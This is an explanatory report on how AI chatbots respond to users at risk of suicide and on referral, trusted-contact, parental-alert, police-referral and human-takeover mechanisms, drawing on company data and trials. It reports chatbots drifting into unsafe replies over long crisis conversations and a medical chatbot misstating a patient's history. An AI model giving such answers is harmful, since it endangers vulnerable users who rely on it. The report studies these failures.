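Other states are following. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Nebraska's new law, for example, takes effect in July 2027.

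### How safely models answer people at risk

A referral leaves the user talking to the model, so the quality of its answers still matters after the banner appears. Much of the detailed testing comes from the developers. Their figures from late 2025 describe models that are now old, but they show which parts of the job were hardest.

| Developer's test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
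| OpenAI: more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | 77% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 91% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| Anthropic: one message showing clear risk | 97.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 98.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic: conversations of several messages | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic: taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 91% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

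Each percentage is the share of replies or conversations that met the developer's own standard. OpenAI chose cases likely to make its models fail, and Anthropic ran its tests without the standing instructions Claude receives in the consumer app. The failure rates therefore do not measure how often ordinary users received a bad answer.

The gap between Anthropic's results for single messages and for longer conversations is more informative. Opus 4.5 almost always responded well to a single message of clear risk, but it failed in about one in seven of the longer scenarios. Ines's disclosure is the easier kind, a single message of clear risk. If she declines the helpline and keeps writing, referral depends on the model managing a long conversation well with someone who has just refused outside help.

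In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide, then give an answer that broke its safety rules many messages later. By October, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI's May 2026 update reported further gains: safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% when the warning signs were spread over separate chats. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 60%, and a model that responds safely only 60% of the time would be a poor choice for talking to someone in danger.

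Clinicians also disagree somewhat about what counts as a good answer. When they judged replies for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% measures agreement with the company's written standard, and experienced clinicians might reject some of the replies that passed.

Outside testers have found a similar gap between how well assistants recognise a crisis and how well they handle the rest of the conversation. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Yet it advised teenagers not to use Claude, an adults-only service, for emotional support. It concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to send someone elsewhere. Transluce's simulations, described earlier,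 support the same conclusion.

These results weaken the argument that a model is useless in a crisis, but they give less support to leaving a model alone with Ines for an hour after she has refused the helpline.

### Whether people use the referral

Even a perfect banner can't help a user who ignores it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how often this happens. It reports that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Some 70% score high for severity, but fewer than 10% of test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline, which is one click away.

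The most useful trial predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied Koko, then a company running an anonymous peer-support app where users posted about their problems and other users replied. The researchers randomly assigned 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017 to one of two versions of the app, then followed the 1,580 whose posts the system classified as a possible crisis.

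Everyone in this group saw a list of crisis services. The control version showed only this list. The other version also asked people how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common worries, each with a short reply. Someone afraid that a helpline would send the police, for example, could learn that this happens in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

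The app asked users whether they had tried any of the services, typically about 11 hours after showing the list. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the group with the extra prompt said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. The prompt led to about one more person using a service for every 11 who received it.

Only 41.3% of participants answered, though. If everyone who didn't answer had ignored the list, use would fall to 20.5% with the prompt and 16.1% without it, a difference of about one person in 23. Those who didn't answer may well have been the ones who most needed help, since a slightly higher proportion of them had been classed as high risk, although that difference could be due to chance. The answers were also self-reported, and a user might say yes because it seemed to be the expected answer. One of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

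Even with these limits, the trial suggests that some people in crisis do act on a referral. On the lower count, about 16% of the control group reported using a service after seeing only a list. But a referral can also miss many people. More than half of those who answered, with or without the prompt, had used no service. Among those who had called themselves "very likely" to use one, 31% had not.

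The trial does not show why the prompt worked. No worry on the menu had a measurable effect on its own, and just asking people whether they would seek help may have made some of them more likely to do it. The trial also does not show whether those who contacted a service became safer.

In the control group, 14.4% said they had used a text line and 4.6% a telephone hotline, though many did not say which service they had tried. People who are already typing may prefer to keep typing, which would favour panels like Google's that offer text and chat as well as a call.

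People's reasons for avoiding the services are also relevant to takeover. Among those who were not "very likely" to use them, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat" and 42.5% did not want the police called. About 31% thought their thoughts were too intense, and 20% did not trust professionals. An operator who joined Ines's conversation would spare her a phone call, but if she feared the police, an operator who could send an ambulance might frighten her more than a helpline number would. The wish to chat is harder to interpret because Koko's users had come to talk to other ordinary people. Someone who chose to talk to a machine might welcome a counsellor in the same window or might not want to talk to a person at all.

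A chatbot might address these worries better than Koko's menu did, and Zuromski and colleagues want to test this. Using a chatbot this way would cost far less than employing a team of operators. Even if only one additional person in 23 contacted a crisis line, a service as large as ChatGPT would send crisis lines tens of thousands more people a week, and those lines would need the staff to answer them.

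## The case for unseen review and an alert to someone else

Unseen review could still work if the user ignores a referral or leaves before an operator can take over the conversation. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation without entering it, dismisses the flag if nobody seems to be in danger, and otherwise alerts someone who knows the user or can reach them in person.

Suppose Ines closed her laptop right after writing that she would end her life tonight. A banner or an operator could no longer help her, but her sister could still call, drive over and stay the night. Her sister may also know whether Ines has been through this before, and she can give an ambulance crew the address.

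The reviewer's job is to stop false alarms from getting that far. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance, so reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. If a novelist's chapter set off the classifier, a reviewer could dismiss the flag and nobody would contact her family. An operator in a live takeover could also read the chat first, but a user in real danger would have to wait while they read.

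### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out the best-documented version of this idea in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays inactive until they do, and if they decline, the user can ask someone else.
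3. Later, an automated system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
6. If they find that there may be a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or app notification. The message mentions only that the user has talked about self-harm in a worrying way, asks the contact to get in touch with them, and links to expert advice. It includes no details of the chat.

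The user does not see the review but does know that an alert is possible. Ines would learn at the fourth step that her sister might hear from OpenAI, before any person had decided whether the flag was right. She would therefore see the notice even if the flag were wrong, and the review could only keep a mistaken alert from reaching her sister. The notice might prompt Ines to call her sister herself, which would be the best result. She might instead remove her sister as a contact in settings, as users can do at any time. OpenAI does not say whether that would stop an alert already under review.

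OpenAI says it strives to review these notifications in under one hour, but it has not published measured review times. That target covers only the review. If Ines wrote at ten in the evening, a reviewer who met the target might alert her sister just before eleven, and her sister would still have to see the message.

She would then have to act without knowing what Ines had written. From OpenAI's description, she could receive much the same message whether Ines had mentioned an old habit of self-harm or a plan for that night. If she assumed the first, she might wait until morning. OpenAI leaves out the details to protect the user's privacy, and some people would probably refuse to name a contact if it included them.

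### Who has a contact, and whether the contact can help

None of this happens for a user who has never heard of the feature. When NPR looked for it in September 2026, its reporter, who already used ChatGPT, had never received a notice about it. Neither had the reporter's editor or several other users. A colleague then opened her first account, and the app didn't mention Trusted Contact during sign-up. This is a small sample, but the sign-up test suggests that many new users hear nothing about the feature.

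OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. It said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. That suggestion could come too late, because the alert works only if the contact has already accepted the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

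Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found it simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues held earlier in the year, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar. They wanted to choose, while they were thinking clearly, someone they could reach out to later. This supports early enrolment more than it supports the alert, since in their version the user makes the contact.

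Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, had doubts about whether the feature would work for people like Ines who have told nobody. People seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, she said, and a chatbot may not be able to overcome that belief. A therapist can help a patient work out whom to choose as a contact. Lockman thought the feature might help some people by connecting them to others, but she wanted research on its effects before believing it saves lives.

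Requiring every user to name a contact, as China's final measures do for the services they cover, would solve low enrolment, but some users would enter a former partner or an invented number just to get past the form. A contact named unwillingly could also be unsafe. A controlling partner, for instance, might use the news that Ines was suicidal against her.

OpenAI's design reduces this danger by letting the user choose the person, requiring that person to accept, and withholding the transcript. But a user may not think to change the contact after a separation. There is no public evidence on how often contacts miss an alert, respond badly or help.

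### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less choice about who learns of their distress. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may then notify the parent if its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversation and receives only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI's head of youth and families says full-time employees review all flagged content first, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. This target is stricter on paper than the one for Trusted Contact, because the hour starts when the teenager writes and includes sending the alert.

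In the Common Sense Media test mentioned earlier, alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The organisation's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reported this in October in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute inferred that the system responds to accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says.

The alerts may instead have depended on how long the accounts had been linked. Accounts with weeks of history had probably been linked for longer, which would fit OpenAI's reply that the alerts may not yet have been active. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue may have caused a delay. The company could settle the dispute by checking its records. Either way, a parent who links the accounts on the night of a crisis cannot count on an alert.

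The test matters beyond ChatGPT because California will soon regulate such alerts. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which takes effect in July 2027 and sets requirements for parental alerts, crisis referrals and age assurance. Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it. The age requirement is relevant to alerts because the Youth AI Safety Institute found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

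A working alert can also go to a parent who is a danger to the teenager. Zuromski and colleagues want to study fear of a parent finding out as one of the obstacles to seeking help, and for a teenager with a violent parent that fear may be well founded. A human reviewer might hold the alert back, but only if the teenager had written about the violence in the chat.

### Threats to others and the police

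OpenAI handles threats against other people through a separate process that can lead it to notify the police. Under the August 2025 policy, OpenAI gave these cases to a small team that could also ban accounts. The process the company described in April 2026 has more stages. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or pass the case on. The most serious cases go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says it notifies the police if the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

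| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Self-harm | Acute distress, including self-harm | Violence against others |
| Users covered | Adults whose contact has accepted | Teenagers with a linked parent | All users |
| What the recipient learns | The general reason, without chat details | What the parent needs to support the teenager | Not stated |
| Stated aim for speed | Review in under an hour | Parent notified within an hour of the prompt | None stated |

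Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI also notifies parents when a teenager with a linked account breaks its rules on violent threats or acts.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. ChatGPT reportedly has more than a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million. We can't tell whether reviewers are too cautious or too quick to call the police without knowing how many cases they examined and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

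### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

One decision not to call the police has shaped this debate most. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, including two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school. The shooter then died by suicide.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The messages described gun violence scenarios over several days, and employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, according to Newser's *Before Mass Shooting, OpenAI Flagged Teen's Activity* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

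OpenAI and those suing it disagree about what happened in between. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning (AP report in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The plaintiffs say the safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, says the reviewers had concluded that the shooter posed a credible risk (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

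Some plaintiffs blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says Lehane was not involved in the original decision. No court has yet tested these allegations.

If the plaintiffs are right, human review worked and the company overruled it. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that excluded someone who described violence without a credible, imminent plan. In either case, a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing, because the flag had already reached people. An operator might not have taken over the chat either, since operators step in when danger seems immediate and this attack was months away.

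OpenAI changed its policy, and by late February it said the new version would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Under the criteria OpenAI described in April, a case can qualify even if the user never states the target, means and timing of an attack. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge in the post describing the criteria.

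The ban achieved little, because the shooter opened a second account. The effect of a call to the police is harder to judge. Israel National News reported that officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The chat logs might have given them evidence of intent that they lacked, or just led to another visit.

In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the other users who wrote about violence that year and hurt nobody. Reviewers would report more of them too if the threshold were lower. Canadian law did not specify a threshold for OpenAI, and CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that Parliament had established no clear framework for what AI companies must do after such a flag.

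### What school monitoring shows about human review

Chatbot companies have published almost nothing about how well their reviewers filter flags. Some outside evidence comes from the United States, where many schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, serves around 1,500 school districts, according to Newsday. The company says trained safety professionals check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to a school. But students suing the district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle outsources the reviews to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

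Many false alarms get through anyway. Gaggle alerted the Lawrence district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them non-issues. The Associated Press worked this out from public records, and Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Vancouver, Washington, the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The Hechinger Report describes many of those alerts as serious and many others as false alarms, including one for an essay about consent.

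The Lawrence result shows that human review doesn't guarantee that most alerts will be real. Reviewers who fear missing a suicide have good reason to forward doubtful cases, which the school or family then has to assess. But these figures do not predict a false-alarm rate for Trusted Contact. The Lawrence total includes other kinds of alert, such as suspected nudity in a photography class, and school officials decided what counted as a non-issue. Students also use school accounts to write essays and joke with friends, while someone like Ines tells a chatbot directly what she intends to do.

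Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One school board member defended it as a trade-off "for the greater good". Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of those students would otherwise have come to harm, or how many a teacher or friend would have noticed.

Review also creates records that can leak. After a records request to the Vancouver schools, reporters found they could open almost 3,500 unredacted student documents without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours but leaves the links open until then because emergency contacts often receive alerts late at night and need to respond quickly. OpenAI's contacts get no transcript, so a forwarded alert exposes far less, but the contacts also have less information to act on.

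### When help is unwanted

A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a phone call from a puzzled sister, but some alerts lead to force. Schools in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic and damaging. The figures do not show how many of the 72 cases involved a child in serious danger, and some of the evaluations may have prevented a suicide attempt.

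The person who receives an alert may also be bound by rules that the reviewer never considered. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion.

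Adults using chatbots face similar consequences. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes how Anthropic's safety systems flagged a woman's entry and a reviewer reported it to the police as a credible threat. Deputies detained her at home, and she faces a charge of making a written threat. The Florida law covers threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person view them, so her case may depend on whether a message to a chatbot qualifies. The reviewer may have been right to worry about other people's safety, but the woman was using the chatbot as a diary.

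Many users objected when OpenAI disclosed its own referrals in 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, a summary of that article, describes the practical dangers. Armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse, and police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Someone could also impersonate another person in a chat to send the police to that person's home, which is known as swatting. And the company may not know where the user is. British Columbia points out that OpenAI held the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name, email address and approximate location, which might be enough to identify the right police force but not the shooter's home.

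OpenAI's policy addresses some of this by involving the police only for threats to others and relying on chosen contacts for self-harm. But someone can be dangerous to themselves and to other people at once, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was. A contact can also bring in the police. If Ines didn't answer the phone, her sister might well call the emergency services, and officers could arrive at the flat without OpenAI having contacted them.

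## Whether an operator reaches the user, and what follows

An alert to Ines's sister fails if she misses it, and a clinician's call fails if Ines doesn't answer. The most detailed evidence on how often flagged users respond comes from the Sona trial, in which clinicians contacted people outside the chat. Three other trials placed staff closer to the conversation, but two of them excluded people in a mental health crisis. Researchers know more about what a counsellor can achieve after making contact, but that evidence comes from crisis lines, whose users had asked to talk to a person.

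### How the Sona trial worked

Glasner and colleagues tested the emergency procedure of Sona, which people can talk or type to, on two groups of American adults, 624 in April 2026 and 650 in July. They recruited through Prolific and CloudResearch, websites where people usually take part in studies for pay, and required participants to have a job or health insurance. The July group also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough disclosures to test the procedure.

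Everyone filled in a depression questionnaire. One question asked how often in the past two weeks they had thought about hurting themselves or felt they would be better off dead, and any answer above "not at all" raised a flag. This threshold is low enough to include someone who had wished to be dead on a few days but had no plan, whereas Ines has decided to end her life tonight. In the second phase, Sona's classifier, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also raised flags based on the full text of finished conversations.

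After a questionnaire flag, the procedure went as follows:

1. The participant saw a message saying that someone from the Sona team would contact them, along with details of the 988 crisis line.
2. An alert appeared in the clinicians' channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the first clinician available claimed it with an "eyes" emoji.
3. The clinician telephoned and asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A yes to any of them led to a fifth question, about thoughts of suicide at that moment.
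4. Participants who had answered yes moved on to a longer assessment and, if they needed one, a safety plan.
5. If nobody answered the phone, the clinician emailed a list of crisis services and tried up to three more calls over three days. In the second phase, clinicians could also send text messages.

If someone was thinking of suicide during the call, the clinician tried to keep them on the line while a colleague phoned the person's emergency contact. The system kept reminding clinicians about each alert until they had recorded what happened.

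### How many people answered

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People flagged | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Flags | 81, all from the questionnaire | 284, including 50 from conversations |
| Mean time from flag to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Median time | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Longest time | 54 minutes | 58 minutes |
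| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |
| People who completed the risk questions | 22 | 53 |

The clinicians were quick, but these times cover only the wait until the first contact attempt, which usually failed to reach anyone. In the second phase, the researchers could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 flags. They also measured from the flag. If Ines had written her message to Sona at ten and kept typing until half past, when the flag was raised, a call at 10:37 would have counted as a seven-minute response. The trial therefore gives no figure for the time to first human message.

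Staffing hours also helped, because participants received the questionnaire only when clinicians were on duty. Clinicians covered weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. in the first phase and around the clock from Monday to Friday in the second. Conversations were harder to schedule, and eight of their 50 flags came on a weekend, compared with three of the 234 questionnaire flags.

Clinicians never reached most of the people flagged, though the share they reached rose from 31% in the first phase to 42.4% in the second. Text messages probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in the second phase, against 58 by telephone and five by email. But the second group had more symptoms at the start, so we can't credit texting with the whole rise. A reply to a text or email also counted as contact, even if the person then declined to talk.

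People who had disclosed suicidal thoughts in conversation may have been more willing to respond than those flagged by a questionnaire. Clinicians completed 21 assessments after the 50 conversation flags (42%) and 50 after the 234 questionnaire flags (21%). These numbers are small, and one person could raise several flags. Still, supporters of live takeover would expect this difference, because writing about suicide to a chatbot is closer to asking for help than ticking a box is.

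Many of the people who never responded to clinicians kept using the Sona chatbot. In the first phase, 48 of 56 had at least one more conversation with it, and in the second, 55 of 99 did. Together they had nearly 1,000 further conversations, so an operator who could write in the chat might have reached them there.

The participants who didn't answer the calls may also have been avoiding people in general, in which case an operator joining the chat would have driven them away. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have ignored the calls on purpose. They also warn that some may have concealed suicidal thoughts, because Sona told everyone before the questionnaire that worrying answers could lead to a call.

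### What the clinicians found

Few of the people who answered were in immediate danger. In the first phase, seven of the 22 people assessed answered yes to at least one of the four risk questions, but none was currently thinking of suicide. In the second, clinicians completed 71 assessments with 53 people. Thirty assessments were negative, 40 showed some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and one showed acute risk. Fifteen people made safety plans. Most of those reached were already receiving mental health care, including 18 of 25 in the first phase. Glasner and colleagues suggest that, when it is safe, involving these people's existing therapists may be better than calling the emergency services.

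In the one acute case, the person's answers to the first questionnaire raised a flag, and clinicians tried to reach them by telephone, email and text without success. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire raised another flag. The person again did not answer the telephone but replied to text messages, writing that they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans. They declined to make a safety plan. The clinician tried the person's emergency contact, got no answer, and asked the county crisis service to check on the person. The service sent police, who spoke to the person directly. The person denied intending suicide and did not go to hospital.

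The participant at greatest known risk was willing to write but not to speak, which supports contact by text, perhaps in the chat itself. But the text conversation did not resolve the concern, and it ended with a police visit. A live operator who got the same answers from Ines would have to decide within minutes whether to request a police visit.

The trial had no control group, so it cannot show whether the calls made anyone safer. Among participants flagged on the first questionnaire who completed another 30 days later, about half no longer reported suicidal thoughts (22 of 47 in the first phase and 45 of 83 in the second). Many did not return the second questionnaire. The researchers have ties to Sona's developer. Their participants had jobs or insurance, so emergencies may have been less common among them than among chatbot users in general.

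### How well Sona's classifier did

Glasner and colleagues tested the classifier separately on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing, active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 harmless ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity 99.4%, but with only 58 cases the true sensitivity could be as low as about 94%.

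The harmless conversations were easy to classify because the researchers left out any with weaker warning signs. Users who joke about dying or mention an attempt years ago are likely to cause more false alarms. The classifier was also given the finished conversation. To summon an operator while Ines was still typing, it would have to classify her message without the messages that followed. That would matter little for a statement as plain as hers, but more for a user who drops hints over an hour.

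Clinicians also reread conversations from the trial, but only those of participants who had already raised a flag, and found no active suicidal thoughts that the classifier had missed. Someone who denied suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and mentioned them indirectly to Sona could have escaped both checks.

### What seven participants thought of the calls

The researchers interviewed seven people from the second phase who had all heard from a clinician, and paid each with a $50 gift card. The interviewees were generally glad to have been contacted, even when they didn't think they needed help. One said the call made them respect the app more because someone was monitoring what they told it. Another said they had probably needed it "a little" and liked the feeling that people were concerned.

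Several were also surprised, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might contact them. One had expected an automated message. Another was uncomfortable giving emergency contact numbers to a stranger who had called without warning. They suggested explaining possible calls on a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, and giving an estimate of how soon a call might come.

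These interviews weaken Daum's objection a little, because they show that unexpected contact from a person can be welcome. But the seven people interviewed can't explain why clinicians failed to reach 155 others, who may include those who most resented the intrusion. The calls also came after the conversation had ended, whereas a clinician who interrupted Ines in the middle of her disclosure would surprise her at a more sensitive time.

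### Therabot: staff call while the chatbot keeps talking

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz and his colleagues, reports a test of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, on people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened after a very small share of them.

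Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that clinicians and researchers reviewed the chatbot's responses and contacted the participant if it had sent something inappropriate. Because the participant had already received the message, a bad answer could do harm before anyone corrected it.

In an emergency, the participant's screen flashed a button that could connect them to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line. A member of the care team also called or texted to assess the risk. Meanwhile, Therabot continued the conversation and tried to calm the crisis, even if the participant refused the team's calls. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who helped design Therabot, told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept something they were already willing to use, and that he feared serious consequences if the chatbot stopped.

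Jacobson's argument also counts against replacing the model, since a Therabot user who ignores the phone can still write to Therabot. But the user may hear two different things at once. Therabot might be leading Ines through a breathing exercise while a clinician on the phone asks whether she has taken any pills.

Therabot's users also treated it almost like a friend, Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. A person who took over the conversation would need to earn some of the same trust, probably at an hour when few clinicians are working.

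### AMIE: a doctor watches every conversation

Google has tested the closest supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a medical chatbot, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Throughout each chat, another doctor, whom the patient couldn't see, watched the patient's shared screen over a video call.

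The supervising doctor had instructions to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

- the doctor feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else;
- the interaction with AMIE was causing the patient significant emotional distress;
- the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to stop.

None of the 100 conversations met these conditions. On three occasions, however, the supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. In one case, the supervisor checked for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

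This arrangement removes the problem of reaching the user, since the doctor is already on the call and talks to every patient afterwards. But it requires a doctor for each conversation, and the patients had agreed to be watched. They were also unlikely to need a doctor to step in, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded patients who came about their mental health. Even among similar patients, zero stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

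Screening by topic has limits. For example, one patient had booked for another complaint, but in the chat it emerged that they wanted to discuss their mental health, and the researchers excluded them from the study.

### Mo: a doctor can take over the chat

Sona is closest to Ines's case in the danger involved, but another medical chatbot is closer in how the human joins the chat. In 2024, the French health insurer Alan added a chatbot called Mo to the service its members use to message doctors. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week experiment in which a doctor could stop Mo at any point and continue the conversation in the same chat, after which Mo did not resume.

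Doctors had to review each message from Mo within 15 minutes after it was sent. They could hide a bad message from the patient, but then had to take over the discussion. Of 1,265 messages, they rated 45 as poor and hid three, so hidden messages led to at most three takeovers. Lizée and colleagues report that none of the three caused harm, but a patient could have had up to 15 minutes to read and act on one.

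The experiment is more informative about a person joining a chat when nothing has gone wrong. After each of the 298 conversations that patients completed with Mo, a doctor wrote in the chat to confirm or add to the advice and answer remaining questions. Patients offered Mo rated their conversations slightly higher than those who dealt only with doctors, at 4.58 against 4.42 out of five. Only 17% of them gave ratings, and Alan's employees ran the study. Even so, the change from machine to human does not seem to have put these patients off.

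They had good reason to accept it, because they had opened the app to ask a doctor a question, and Mo had offered to help while they waited. Of those who answered that offer, 19% declined it and waited for the doctor. Ines made the opposite choice. The experiment also excluded people like her, because under Alan's rules anyone showing signs of mental distress went to a human from the start. This avoids a takeover mid-crisis if the signs appear early enough.

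| | How a person reached the user | What the chatbot did meanwhile | How often staff stepped in | People in a mental health crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sona, second phase | Telephone, text or email | Its conversation had ended, or the user had filled in a questionnaire | 98 successful contacts after 284 flags | Included |
| Therabot | Telephone or text | Kept talking | 15 times for safety, 13 to correct a response | Included |
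| AMIE | Already on a video call | Would have stopped | No stops, three remarks | Excluded |
| Mo | In the same chat | Stopped for good | Three messages hidden | Sent to a human from the start |

Hippocratic AI, an American company, also designs its agents to hand over to nurses, but Brodeur and colleagues note that the agents do only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis. None of these results show how a suicidal user responds when a person replaces the model mid-conversation.

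### What talking to a crisis counsellor achieves

Most people who call crisis lines say the call helped. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the American line in 2020 and 2021. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

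The service is probably less effective than these figures suggest. Counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to pass on their details, and researchers completed interviews with just over a third of them. The counsellors asked only at the end of the call, so anyone who hung up early was left out, as was anyone who needed the emergency services. The study had no comparison group, and a person who is alive two weeks later may credit the call with a decision they would have made anyway. The federal agency that set up the line paid for the study.

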